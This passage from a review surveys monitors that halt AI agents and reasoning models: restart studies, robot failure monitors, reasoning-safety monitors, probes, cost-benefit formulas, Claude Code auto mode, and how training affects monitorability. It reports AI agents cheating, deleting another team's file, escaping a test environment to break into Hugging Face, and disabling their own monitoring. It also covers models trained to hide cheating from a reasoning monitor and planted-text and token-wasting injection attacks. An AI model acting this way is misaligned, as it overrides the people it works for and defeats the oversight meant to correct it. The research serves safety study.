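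The strongest evidence for clean restarts comes from Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*. They measured *q* for individual runs by letting the agent continue many times from the same point, whereas Jain and Vedam estimated it from the few attempts still unfinished at a given call.

1. Run a coding agent eight times on each of 150 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, with up to 100 steps per run. Select failed runs on tasks that the agent solved two to six times.
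2. Rebuild the project as it was at a chosen step by repeating the recorded commands. If any output differs from the record, discard the run.
3. Give the agent its history up to that step and let it continue with the steps that remain, at least eight times at each of the main checkpoints. The share of successes is the *prefix value*, which corresponds to *q*.
4. From the original eight runs, calculate the share that succeeded within the remaining number of steps. This is the *restart value*, which corresponds to *s*.
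5. Find the first step at which the restart value exceeds the prefix value by at least 10 percentage points.

With Qwen3.6-27B as the agent's model, this gave measurements for 47 failed runs, averaging 331 continuations each. Thirty of the runs had a step that met the condition, on average step 7. Shen and colleagues then ran eight real restarts for each of the 30, with the same remaining budget. The restarts succeeded 39% of the time, compared with 26% for continuing.

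One of these runs was on an issue in the machine-learning library scikit-learn. Every continuation from an early step succeeded, but by step 19, before the agent had edited any code, none did. Seven of eight restarts from that point solved the issue. Shen and colleagues had four models judge the full transcript of the failed run, and none found a mistake.

Thirteen of the 30 restart points in the overall comparison are at step 0, before the agent has done anything, so restarting and continuing are the same action there and any measured difference is chance. In the results for individual runs, restarts from these points succeeded 26% of the time and continuations 27%. At the other 17 points, restarts succeeded 49% of the time and continuations 25%, so the advantage at real restart points was about twice as large as the overall figures suggest. This advantage is probably somewhat overstated,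 because a step is more likely to qualify as a restart point if its continuations fail by chance.

Shen and colleagues chose the restart points using information that a live monitor would not have. They knew that all of these runs had failed, and they ran hundreds of continuations to find the points. They estimate that restarting there would raise the success rate on the affected tasks from 44% to 57%, assuming that the monitor never restarts a run that would have succeeded. Restarting every run at step 10 would lower the rate to 37%.

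Restarting at the first step a judge model marked as a mistake also lowered the success rate, by 3 to 8 points. Two of the judges marked a mistake in eight of ten successful runs. In failed runs, the agent's measured chance of success didn't drop at two thirds of the marked steps.

The affected tasks, which the agent solved two to six times, are also a minority, at only 21 of the 150. The agent solved 77 tasks every time and 28 never. If nothing changed on the other tasks, a gain of 13 points on these 21 would be less than 2 points over all 150. With a weaker model, Qwen3.5-9B, the estimated gain on the affected tasks was only 5 points, because that agent rarely succeeded in the steps that remained.

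These results are compatible with those of Srinivasan and colleagues. Some attempts become much worse than a fresh start, often while the agent is still exploring, but the monitors tested so far can't reliably identify them.

### Robots and the price of a false alarm

In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) used the same kind of branching to test whether individual alarms were worth acting on. They studied simulated robot arms controlled by two models that turn camera images and written instructions into movements. A simulator can save and restore its exact state, so they could return to any checkpoint and try different actions from there. They generated 128,340 branches from 1,562 runs, 262 of which failed.

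At each checkpoint, the robot either continued the task or first carried out a fixed recovery routine, in which it stopped, lowered and released any object it was holding, and drew back its arm. In one set of 66 failures, 14 contained a checkpoint from which continuing had an estimated chance of success of at least 50%. Adding the routine as a second option raised that number to 34. In some other settings, the routine made recovery less likely. Whether an alarm comes too late therefore depends on which recovery actions the robot can take.

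Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues also calculated the value of stopping the robot and resetting the scene. They assumed that the operator retries until the task is done, so a mistaken stop costs time and a reset but never loses the task. Let *c* be the cost of one step, with the cost of a reset set to 1. Let *T* be the length of a failing run, *t* the step at which the monitor stops it, and *C* the average cost of completing a task without a monitor. The highest false-positive rate at which the monitor still pays for itself is

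φ* = ((1 − *q*)/*q*) × τ*c*(*T* − *t*) / (Δ + *C*),

where Δ is the cost of the reset minus the cost of the steps that a false alarm cuts short. The numerator reflects what the monitor saves by ending failures early, and the denominator is the price of one false alarm.

One of the monitors raised an alarm when the robot arm had stopped moving for too long. On one robot model, it caught 88% of failures, at step 133 of 220 on average. Because only 14% of runs failed, the break-even false-positive rate, φ*, was 1.0%. The researchers had set the alarm threshold for a false-positive rate of 5%, and the rate on new runs was 7.3%, so the monitor made completing a task less efficient. Even for a detector that recognised every failure at the first step, the break-even rate would be only 2.0% to 3.3% on the two main sets of tasks.

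The real monitors had favourable results on standard measures of detection and timing in 61 of 75 cases, but when measured by cost, none of 15 evaluations showed an improvement over never intervening. A timer that stopped every run at step 168 added far less cost than the monitor that watched for lack of movement. All the failed runs reached the 220-step limit, so step count alone could separate them perfectly from successes once the runs were over, which inflated the detection scores.

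The low ceiling depends on how many resources a reset takes, which Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues set at ten times those of a typical successful run. The monitor still failed to break even when they reduced that to twice as many. If resets took no resources, the same formula would put the monitor's break-even rate at about 15%, and its actual rate of 7.3% would be acceptable. A coding agent is closer to that case because making a clean copy of a project takes almost no resources. False alarms can still do harm under a fixed budget, because the replacement may run out of tokens and leave the task unsolved.

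## Halting reasoning that turns unsafe

When a coding agent fails to fix a fault, letting it continue wastes tokens. An agent that deletes another team's files or publishes private data does damage that a restart can't undo, and it may still complete its task. A monitor therefore has to stop the agent before the harmful step, and a missed alarm can do far more harm than a wasted run.

### A second model that checks each step

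*Beyond Content Safety* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) introduces the Reasoning Safety Monitor, a language model that reads another model's reasoning as it is generated and interrupts it at the first bad step. The paper uses "unsafe" for reasoning that has gone wrong, either on its own or because of an attack. A logically sound plan to cause harm is outside the monitor's scope.

The paper defines six kinds of error. Its examples use a problem in which someone sells 48 clips in April and half as many in May, for a total of 72.

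| Error | Example |
|---|---|
| Misinterpretation | The model takes "half as many" to mean twice as many |
| Logical fallacy | Sales halved in May, so the model halves the total as well |
| Calculation error | The model adds 48 and 24 and gets 62 |
| Reasoning loop | The model rechecks 48/2 = 24 without end |
| Goal deviation | The model turns to the history of the paper clip |
| Premature conclusion | The model answers 96 without any reasoning |

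The monitor needs no training, only a prompt that contains these definitions.

1. Cut the reasoning into steps at blank lines, or after 512 tokens without one.
2. Give the monitor the problem and every step so far.
3. Have it judge only the newest step, and tell it not to flag guesses or questions such as "Is Y possible?"
4. If it finds an error, stop the generation and record the type of error, the faulty passage and an explanation.

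Wang and colleagues tested the monitor on 600 faulty chains of reasoning, two thirds of them produced by attacks. Gemini 3 Flash, used as the monitor, found the first bad step in 92.0% of the chains. The best alternative, a process reward model, found it in 74.3%. Without the six definitions, Gemini's rate fell to 59.3%. The definitions raised the rate of an open model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, by only 1.5 points.

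On two collections of correct chains, the monitor falsely flagged 2.07% and 5.75% of the chains, compared with 3.63% and 41.09% for the process reward model. These rates are per chain, so they already account for repeated checks within each chain, but a long agent run would give the monitor more chances to err.

In live tests, Wang and colleagues attacked DeepSeek-V3.2 with planted text that steers a model towards an answer the attacker chose. The monitor cut the attack's success rate from 89% to 0.5%. This result is impressive only because the false-alarm rate is low, since a monitor that halted every chain would cut the success rate to 0%.

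The monitor runs in parallel with the model, so it adds little delay. Under the same attack, responses took 1.04 times as long with the monitor as without it. On ordinary arithmetic problems they took 0.86 times as long, probably because the monitor cut some wrong chains short. That figure therefore doesn't show that the checks add no delay. The monitor rereads the whole chain at every step, so its token use grows at an increasing rate, as an agent's does.

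### Following a probe through the reasoning

A monitor that reads only the reasoning text can miss harm that appears later in the response. In *Monitoring the Internal Monologue*, Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues (2026) found that the reasoning looked safe but the response was harmful in 3% to 12% of cases, depending on the model and dataset. They therefore trained probes on the hidden states of seven models to predict whether the coming response would be harmful.

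A probe that reads only the latest token is erratic. The probability it gave moved by 0.26 on average from one token to the next. To steady it, the researchers keep a running maximum. A small network converts the hidden state at token *i* into a list of numbers *u*ᵢ, and the probe reads

*z*ₜ = max(*u*₁, …, *u*ₜ),

with the maximum taken separately for each position in the list. The resulting probabilities, one per token, form a *probe trajectory*. On a standard set of risky prompts, the average ROC-AUC was 0.72 for the latest token alone and 0.925 with the maximum over all tokens.

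A second classifier then uses features of the curve's shape, such as its slope, its variability and its final value relative to its peak. Chrabąszcz and colleagues tested this in 112 combinations of model, training data and test data. In the 34 where the single reading scored below 0.70, using the shape raised the score by 0.217 on average. Where the single reading already scored well, it helped little or not at all.

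The largest gains need careful interpretation because reversing the scores of a probe that ranks responses backwards can account for part of the improvement. One probe for Gemma 4 12B had a ROC-AUC of 0.31 on an unfamiliar dataset, so it tended to rank harmless responses as more harmful than harmful ones. Reversing its scores would have given 0.69. A shape classifier reached 0.80 on the same dataset after training on the original one, where the probe ranked responses correctly. The classifier is unlikely to have learned the reversal from that training data, so the shape seems to carry extra information.

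The value at which the curve settled was the most informative feature for predicting harmful responses, and predictions improved as the reasoning went on. Such a monitor is therefore better at withholding a finished response than at stopping the reasoning early. The first 5% of the reasoning was nearly enough to predict errors in mathematics, which suggests that those probes were again detecting the difficulty of the problem.

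The shape helped least when safe-looking reasoning led to a harmful response, which is where it was most needed. In these cases, the shape and the single reading each caught about 40% of harmful responses at a 5% false-positive rate, with no significant difference between them.

Some of the signs that a text monitor misses may still be in the text. In an Alignment Forum post, Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues compared GPT-5.2 as a monitor with probes and with a simple classifier based on word frequencies. In one task, a user repeatedly told Gemma 3 27B that its answers were wrong, and the monitor had to predict whether the model would run a command to delete itself. The simpler methods did much better than GPT-5.2 on this task, and the best of them beat it on six of the nine tasks. However, the simpler methods had training examples for each task, while GPT-5.2 had at most a description and a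 few examples.

### One monitor for several aims

Probes need training data for each kind of harm. *SOMA* (Qian, Shi and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a monitor that takes instructions in ordinary language. The monitor is built on Jev, a commercial model that reads a text and a statement about it and quickly returns the probability that the statement is true. For each new aim, the operator writes a statement to check, a reminder to insert into the reasoning, and text that ends the reasoning if the reminder fails.

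SOMA pauses the reasoning about every 256 tokens and asks Jev for the probability *p* that the unwanted behaviour is present. It then updates a running score:

*S* ← max(0, *S* + log(*p* / (1 − *p*))).

A probability above 50% raises the score and one below 50% lowers it. When the score first rises above zero, SOMA inserts the reminder and resets the score. If the score later reaches a threshold *h*, SOMA forces the model to answer or decline.

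Suppose *h* is 1.5 and the first probability is 0.7. The score becomes 0.85, so SOMA inserts the reminder and resets the score to zero. If the next three probabilities are 0.7, 0.4 and 0.8, the score becomes 0.85, then 0.44, then 1.83, and SOMA takes over at the third.

Qian and colleagues tested SOMA for two purposes on two 8-billion-parameter models. When used to reduce needless rechecking, it cut the models' token use by 36% and 16%, not counting the calls to Jev, with slightly higher average accuracy. When used to stop models from answering questions that lack necessary information, it raised the share of these questions that Qwen3-8B declined from 70.5% to 87.2%. But the model also declined 8.0% of the answerable questions, up from 2.4%.

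Reminders alone saved some tokens but hardly changed how often the models declined unanswerable questions. In one case, Qwen3-8B immediately identified that a fraction's denominator was incomplete, but it made an assumption and answered after 6,148 tokens. With SOMA, it carried on after the reminder, and SOMA's takeover then made it decline after 1,392 tokens.

To set the threshold *h*, Qian and colleagues run SOMA on 200 practice questions and count the answers that the intervention changes from right to wrong. They pick the lowest threshold whose count is within a chosen tolerance of the minimum. This limits the damage from mistaken takeovers, but setting the threshold for a safety monitor would also require counting the harm it fails to prevent. They suggest jailbreak defence as a future use but have not tested it. They also have not tested several aims at once, where each added statement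 could cause its own false alarms.

### Runaway token use

An attacker can also waste a model's computation by hiding an irrelevant, laborious task in a document the model reads. In *RecurGuard*, Aziz and Kibria (2026) reproduced such attacks, which made models write about 20 times as many tokens as usual and often left the user without an answer. Content filters tend to miss them because the planted task looks harmless.

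RecurGuard divides the reasoning into chunks of 64 words and, like PUMA, measures how similar their content is. It checks whether a chunk resembles recent ones, whether it adds new material, and whether it is closer to the user's question than to earlier reasoning. The last measure is

progress = similarity to the question − highest similarity to any earlier chunk.

A chunk with a similarity of 0.1 to the question and 0.9 to an earlier chunk scores −0.8, which is below the alarm level of −0.738. RecurGuard halts the model when all three measures are abnormal for three chunks in a row.

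On a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, the monitor detected 99% of one type of attack and 92% of another. It raised no false alarms on 150 new harmless questions, which puts the true false-alarm rate below about 2.5%. Filters based on output length wrongly flagged 69% and 80% of ordinary programming answers. The progress measure alone caught the same 99% without false alarms, so the other two added little in that test.

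Aziz and Kibria also tested attacks designed to avoid detection. When the planted task stayed close to the user's question throughout, RecurGuard missed it, but the model soon answered and used only 2.2 times its normal tokens. A task that merely shared the question's topic increased token use 11.9-fold, and about half of these attacks escaped both RecurGuard and a companion check on the final answer.

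### Weighing harm against lost work

A monitor that saves tokens can gain no more from a correct alarm than the cost of the rest of the run. A safety monitor may prevent a loss many times larger. Let *p* be the probability that the run will do harm if it continues, *H* the cost of that harm, and *V* the value lost by stopping a harmless run. If a harmful run has no value of its own, the operator should halt when

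*pH* > (1 − *p*)*V*, or *p* > *V* / (*V* + *H*).

If the harm would cost 99 times as much as a lost run, halting is right at any probability above 1%.

The same comparison gives the highest acceptable false-positive rate. Let *b* be the share of runs that turn harmful. The monitor prevents harm worth *b*τ*H* per run and loses (1 − *b*)φ*V* through false alarms, so it pays for itself when

φ < *b*τ*H* / ((1 − *b*)*V*).

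The table assumes that 0.8% of runs turn harmful and that the monitor catches 90% of them in time.

| Cost of a bad run that continues, compared with a lost good run | Highest acceptable false-positive rate |
|---|---|
| One tenth | 0.07% |
| Equal | 0.73% |
| 10 times | 7.3% |
| 100 times | 73% |

The top row is typical of monitors that halt runs to save tokens, where a bad run wastes only its remaining computation. A 2% false-positive rate would be far too high for that purpose, but it is easily justified when the harm is ten times as bad as a lost run.

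When the harm is very serious, missed cases matter more than false alarms. Without a monitor, this agent is worth running only if the harm is less than 124 times the value of a good run. A monitor with 90% recall and a 2% false positive rate raises that limit to about 1,200 times. Above that, the harm from runs the monitor misses outweighs all the useful work, and the operator shouldn't run the agent. The size of the harm, *H*, is often a guess, so it's worth checking whether the decision changes if the guess is ten times too high or too low.

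### Rare cheating and false alarms

In its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, the security company Gray Swan measured the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in shared storage and deleted a large file that another team was still using.

The table applies a hypothetical monitor with 90% recall and 2% false positives to 10,000 runs of each of five models. The rate for Gemini 4 Neon comes directly from Gray Swan, and the others come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

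| Model | Cheating rate | Correct alarms | False alarms | Precision | Cheating runs missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 72 | 198 | 27% | 8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% | 369 | 192 | 66% | 41 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 720 | 184 | 80% | 80 |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | 4,581 | 98 | 98% | 509 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | 5,652 | 74 | 99% | 628 |

The monitor is equally good in every row. Nearly three in four alarms on GPT-6.2 Astra are false because it cheats so rarely, but it also has the fewest undetected cases. An operator who judged the monitor by its precision would rate it worst on the model that cheats least. A real monitor's recall may also vary between models, since a model that seldom cheats may do so less obviously.

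A second check on the flagged runs can raise precision. If it had the same error rates as the first and made its mistakes independently, precision at a cheating rate of 0.8% would rise from 27% to 94%, while recall would fall from 90% to 81%. Two monitors that read the same text will probably share some mistakes, so the real gain would be smaller.

### Pausing for review

When most alarms are false, pausing the run for a person to check may be better than ending it. Let *p* now be the precision of the alarms, *R* the cost of a review and *m* the share of harmful runs that the reviewer lets through. If the reviewer never stops a good run, the cost per alarm is

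- (1 − *p*)*V* for ending the run;
- *R* + *pmH* for pausing it.

Suppose that a good run has a value of 100, a harmful run −1,000 and a review −5. At the precision of 27%, ending the run loses about 73 per alarm on average. Pausing it for review loses about 18 if the reviewer misses 5% of harmful runs, but about 235 if the reviewer misses 86%.

The higher figure comes from a study in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers use its coding agent, which asked for permission before running commands. In each session, Anthropic replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command, and testers rejected it only 13.6% of the time. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

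These testers saw one dangerous command among many routine ones. A reviewer who sees only flagged actions, a quarter of them harmful, might be more careful, but the study doesn't test this. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose.

A pause has to preserve the run and prevent further harm in the meantime. Pausing works better for an agent that is about to send an email than for one halfway through moving a live database, where stopping may itself do damage.

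### Monitors that developers run

Anthropic's auto mode reviews each of the agent's actions before it takes effect and blocks those that look destructive or send data outside the user's environment. After a block, the agent usually finds another way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the system goes back to asking the user for permission. A false alarm that blocks one action does much less harm than one that ends the run.

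The classifier first runs a fast filter that flags anything suspicious, then a slower check that reasons about only the flagged actions. In Anthropic's tests on 10,000 real actions, the filter alone wrongly flagged 8.5% and the full system 0.4% (gu-log, 2026). At that rate, a session of 200 harmless actions would contain almost one false block on average. BestHub's *What Problem Does Claude Code's Auto Mode Actually Solve?* reports that the classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent overstepped its instructions, and 5.7% of 1,000 artificial data leaks.

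Auto mode did much worse in a separate stress test. BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes 128 scenarios that varied how much an action would affect and how risky it was. Claude Sonnet 4.6 took 253 actions in the test. Auto mode missed 115 of the 142 it should have blocked (81.0%) and blocked 22 of the 111 acceptable ones (19.8%). Error rates measured on ordinary work evidently don't carry over to cases chosen to be difficult.

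In the August 2026 study, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands shown to the testers, but Anthropic gave no new false-positive rate. Anthropic also reported that about 10% of sessions at one customer, Gusto, included a block, and took this as evidence that the system works without slowing legitimate tasks, but that doesn't follow without a count of how many blocks were correct. The actions blocked inside Anthropic included an attempt to shut down processes across about 2,000 units of a computing cluster, and deletions that would have destroyed training jobs in progress.

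In July 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the AI company Hugging Face in search of answers to a security test, InternetUA reports. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published the following month, lists expanded monitoring of reasoning among the new safeguards. OpenAI monitors its own agents in several layers. *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists probes on the models' activations, a model that reviews behaviour, an investigating agent and an automated investigation, followed by a human response.

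OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a separate system that can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause a job. An agent that issues a command every five seconds could run seven more in that time, on top of those it ran before the decision. Auto mode avoids this delay by checking each action before it runs, but it has to check the harmless ones too.

Control Room also stops model output if Control Room itself fails, so an outage interrupts good runs as well as bad ones. If a monitor's only purpose is to save tokens, it would be more sensible to let every run continue until the monitor is working again.

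## Whether monitored models learn to avoid being halted

A model can learn to avoid a monitor only if the monitor's decisions reach the model. A developer may let those decisions affect the model's reward during training, or the model may find out about the monitor from its context, such as a system prompt or a message about an earlier halt. An operator may also add a monitor only at deployment, once the model is finished. Nearly all the monitors described so far watched finished models, so their error rates may not hold for a model trained with them.

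### A finished model and a monitor at deployment

Using a language model doesn't change its weights, so after a monitor halts a run, the next run begins with the same tendencies. The model therefore doesn't get better at avoiding the monitor, even after a thousand halts.

The monitor's decisions can still influence the next model through the choice of training data. Developers sometimes train new models on transcripts from older ones, and they may leave out the runs that a monitor stopped. Suppose 100 runs do harm. The reasoning mentions the harmful step in 80 of them, and the monitor catches 90% of these. It catches 10% of the other 20. In total it catches 74 runs and misses 26, of which 8 mention the harmful step and 18 don't. If the next model's harmful runs have the same mix as those 26, the same monitor will catch only 35% of them. The new model may well do harm less often, since its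 training data contain about a quarter as many harmful examples. But the remaining harm is harder to detect, even though nobody trained the model to hide anything.

Repeated retuning can have the same effect. Suppose an operator tries several prompts or model versions and keeps the one that the monitor halts least. If 10% of runs are harmful and the monitor has 90% recall and a 2% false-positive rate, it halts 10.8% of runs. A version that does harm half as often lowers this to 6.4%. A version that does just as much harm, but in ways that halve the monitor's recall, lowers it to 6.3%, so an operator who looks only at the halt rate would choose it over the safer version.

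Developers can deliberately use failures in deployment to improve a model, but only if somebody notices them. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes new kinds of failure in a long-running model during limited internal use. OpenAI paused access and used these failures to build new evaluations and improve the model's alignment.

### ESPO: halting runs during training

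In *reinforcement learning*, a monitor's decisions can directly affect what a model learns. The model attempts many problems, a program scores the answers, and training makes the choices behind high-scoring attempts more likely. Many attempts go wrong early but continue for thousands of tokens. *ESPO* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) cuts such attempts short. It extends PPO, a standard algorithm in which a second network, the *value network*, estimates how much reward an unfinished attempt will earn.

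1. After each token, compute how far the model departed from its favourite choice: *g* = log(probability of the most likely token) − log(probability of the chosen token).
2. Standardise *g* with its average and spread over earlier batches.
3. Update a running average: *z* ← 0.9*z* + 0.1 × (standardised *g*).
4. Stop the attempt if *z* > *β* × max(*V*, 0.2), where *V* is the value network's estimate.
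5. Give the stopped attempt a reward of −1.
6. Adjust *β* as training goes on, to keep the share of stopped attempts near 25%.

If the most likely token has a probability of 60% and the model chooses one with 5%, *g* is log 12, or about 2.5. If it chooses the most likely token, *g* is zero. The running average mostly reflects the last 20 or so tokens, so the rule stops an attempt when it has a burst of unlikely choices and its prospects are already poor. Suppose the standardised value is 3 for every token and *β* is at its starting value of 7. The rule stops an attempt with *V* at 0.2 after six such tokens, but never stops one with *V* at 0.5, because the threshold is then 3.5 and the average can't exceed 3. Since *V* is unreliable early in training, Li and colleagues leave the rule switched off until the value network has settled.

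The ESPO experiments used distilled DeepSeek models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, trained on mathematics problems. With ESPO, the larger model averaged 73.2% on three benchmarks, compared with 71.2% for ordinary PPO, and generated 22% fewer tokens during training. Stopping the same share of attempts at random gave 42.4% on AIME 2024, compared with 46.3% for ESPO and 45.3% for PPO, so the benefit depends on which attempts the rule stops and where it stops them.

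To count how often the rule would stop a correct attempt, Li and colleagues let attempts run past the stopping point and excluded the extra tokens from training. They report an average false-positive rate of 2.7%, measured on the smaller model, but define it both as the share of correct attempts that the rule stops and as the share of all attempts in a batch that are correct and stopped. φ is the rate among correct attempts, so if 60% of attempts would have succeeded, it is 2.7% under the first definition and 4.5% under the second. With a quarter of all attempts stopped, about nine in ten stops would be right under either definition, and the rule would stop a little under 60% of failing attempts.

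Li and colleagues acknowledge that the rule reacts late or not at all when the model is confidently wrong, because the model gives its wrong step a high probability and *g* stays near zero.

### What the penalty could reward

Li and colleagues did not test whether training changes the kinds of error the model makes, so this argument is inferred from the rewards. A stopped attempt earns −1. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, avoiding a stop on an attempt that still fails raises the reward by 1, as much as turning a wrong answer into a right one. Stops become rarer if the model makes fewer errors, which is the purpose of the method, but also if it makes its remaining errors more confidently. Training would reinforce both changes because both avoid the penalty.

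Suppose that 40 of 100 attempts fail, 30 of them hesitantly and 10 confidently, and that the rule catches 70% of the hesitant failures and 10% of the confident ones. Its recall is 55%. After training, 10 attempts fail hesitantly and 20 confidently. The success rate has risen from 60% to 70%, so a benchmark that measures only accuracy would show an improvement, but the rule's recall has fallen to 30%.

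The penalty could also discourage useful hesitation. A model that pauses to reconsider may choose several unlikely tokens in a row before it corrects itself, and each time the monitor mistakenly halts it for this, the penalty trains it not to reconsider.

Some features of ESPO work against these effects. Because the rule standardises *g* and adjusts *β*, a model that became uniformly more confident would gain little. Li and colleagues also found that ESPO's model spread its probability more widely during training than PPO's did, whereas simple avoidance should have made its choices more cautious. Its attempts also did not become shorter than PPO's when they ran to the end. But these results are averages over all attempts, and in the example above, confidence on failing attempts could rise while the overall average stayed the same.

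Without the penalty, accuracy on AIME 2024 fell from 46.3% to 43.7%, and the model generated 7% more tokens during training. These results show that the model responds to being stopped, but not whether it does this by reasoning better or by making errors that are harder to detect.

A rule that stops a fixed 25% of attempts must stop some good ones once fewer than 25% would fail. The measured false-positive rate suggests that this was rare in these experiments, but a stronger model or an easier set of problems would need a lower stopping rate.

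### S-GRPO: rewarding correct early answers

*S-GRPO* (Dai, Yang and Si, 2025) also interrupts the model during training, but its reward depends on whether the model's answer after the interruption is correct. The model first writes a complete trace. The training program then picks eight random points in it, inserts "Time is limited, stop thinking and start answering" at each, and collects an answer. The first correct answer gets a reward of 1, the second 1/2, the third 1/4, and so on. Wrong answers get 0. The program subtracts the group's average from each reward, and training favours the answers whose result is positive.

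| Exit, from earliest to latest | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | Wrong | Right | Right | Wrong | Right |
| Reward | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Reward minus average | −0.35 | +0.65 | +0.15 | −0.35 | −0.10 |

In this example, training discourages even the last correct answer, because the model could have given it earlier.

Dai and colleagues tested four models on five benchmarks in mathematics and science. The paper's summary reports traces 35.4% to 61.1% shorter and accuracy gains of 0.72 to 6.08 points, but some of its averages don't match the individual scores. Recalculating from those scores gives traces 40.4% to 61.1% shorter and gains of 0.72 to 3.92 points. When rewards weren't halved and every correct answer earned the same, Qwen3-8B's traces hardly shortened. When only the earliest correct answer earned anything, the traces were shorter than with the full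 method, but accuracy was 2.6 points lower.

A model gains nothing in this training by appearing finished or confident, because the program checks each answer against the correct one. This requires problems with known answers, such as those in mathematics, which many agent tasks lack. A later method, *Step-GRPO*, shows the model shortened, high-confidence traces during training and penalises redundant steps. If confidence helps determine which traces the model learns from, a monitor that relies on confidence may become less informative after training, though this too is an inference.

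Training a model to reason more briefly can affect a monitor that reads the reasoning, even when the training isn't meant to hide anything. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) rewarded OpenAI's 120-billion-parameter gpt-oss model for shorter correct reasoning. They then had another model rate, from 0 to 4, how completely and clearly the reasoning explained the output. After 200 training steps, the average rating on GPQA Diamond had fallen from 3.79 to 3.48, with smaller falls on AIME and MMLU-Pro.

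### Reasoning that reveals less after training

Researchers call a model's reasoning *monitorable* if a monitor can use it to infer what the model is doing. In *Monitoring Monitorability*, Guan, Wang and colleagues introduced OpenAI's tests of this property and warned that changes in training or scale could weaken it. A common score multiplies the share of bad behaviour the monitor flags by the share of clean runs it does not flag. A monitor that flags 90% of bad behaviour and 5% of clean runs scores about 0.86.

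The most direct evidence comes from Anwar and colleagues, who trained a 7-billion-parameter model on short programming tasks to pass the visible tests without triggering a monitor of its reasoning. They then selected a version that often failed hidden tests and concealed this in its reasoning. The monitor flagged 1.4% of this version's cheating runs and 2.9% of its other runs. Because they chose this version for its concealment, the result shows how badly a monitor can fail, but not how often such training produces that failure.

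They were able to undo part of the damage by rewarding reasoning that makes the model's output easier to predict. For one prompt *x*, the model writes several lines of reasoning *z*ₖ, each followed by an output. The reward for output *o*ᵢ and its own reasoning *z*ᵢ is

(1/|*o*ᵢ|) × [log π(*o*ᵢ | *x*, *z*ᵢ) − log(average of π(*o*ᵢ | *x*, *z*ₖ) over all *k*)],

where π is the probability the model gives to the output and |*o*ᵢ| is the output's length. Reasoning about something unrelated to the output earns little, because the output is then no more likely after that reasoning than after any other. No monitor takes part, so the model has no particular monitor to avoid. A further constraint limits changes in which outputs follow from a given line of reasoning, which makes it costly for the model to develop a private code.

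After this training, the monitor caught 37.4% of the cheating and wrongly flagged 3.9% of other runs. Without the constraint, it caught 54.5% but wrongly flagged 20.1%. Rewarding longer reasoning alone raised the share of cheating caught only to 3.9%, so length explains little of the recovery.

A model can become harder to monitor even if no monitor was used in its training. In *Controllable Chains of Thought Can Reveal Less, Even Without Evasion Training*, Yong, Arnav and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5 rewrite the reasoning for 15,000 solved mathematics problems in the voices of different characters, then trained gpt-oss-20b on the result. No example involved hiding anything, yet when the trained model had a covert second task, it mentioned that task in its reasoning less often than the original model did. The monitorability score averaged 0.94 for the original model and 0.68 for the trained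 one. An explicit instruction to hide the task lowered it to 0.22.

The same study found that the original model has little control over its reasoning. Its monitorability changed relatively little when it was told to hide. Control also weakened as reasoning got longer. Even in the trained model, covert tasks that needed extended reasoning or many steps remained much easier to detect. A prompt asking for openness restored much of the monitorability that the training had removed.

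OpenAI has described its models' reasoning as "generally interpretable and easy to monitor", while warning that this may not last. It has since found GPT-6 Astra less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists possible causes of such losses, including rewards that don't match what developers want, reasoning that accidentally influences grading, and reasoning that a model doesn't put into words.

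OpenAI and Anthropic have both accidentally graded models' reasoning during training. According to Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, models that scored some of OpenAI's training runs could read the reasoning, including in 1.5% of the runs used to train GPT-5.4 Thinking. The share was about 8% for three Anthropic models, and Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* criticises the company for taking a long time to notice the error.

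OpenAI's checks found no clear loss of monitorability. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, mostly agrees with that analysis but points out that the checks could miss a rare effect. If a model mentioned a dangerous goal in 0.1% of the graded runs and received a lower score only for those, the penalty would affect about 15 runs in a million overall. Because training runs are very large, the model might still learn not to mention the goal, yet the average monitorability score would hardly change. The case is hypothetical, and Redwood considers it unlikely.

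### A model that knows about its monitor

A model can respond to a monitor without training if its context mentions one. In RestartSmart, for example, the new coding agent's prompt includes information about the aborted attempt, and an agent in Claude Code can see that auto mode has blocked its command. The model's weights stay the same, so what it learns lasts only as long as the context, unless developers later train on the transcript.

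OpenAI notes that models' awareness of being evaluated has already affected the results of behavioural tests. If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, the monitor's recall measured there may not hold in ordinary use. The experiments by Yong and colleagues suggest that knowing about a monitor is not enough to evade it, since the original model had little success when instructed to hide. Agents can also interfere with a monitor instead of changing their reasoning. In October 2026, OpenAI reported two cases in which agents took routine coding instructions as permission to weaken their own monitoring, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). OpenAI said this might be "benign" over-persistence but that it had no "satisfying explanation".

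### Recall after training under a halting monitor

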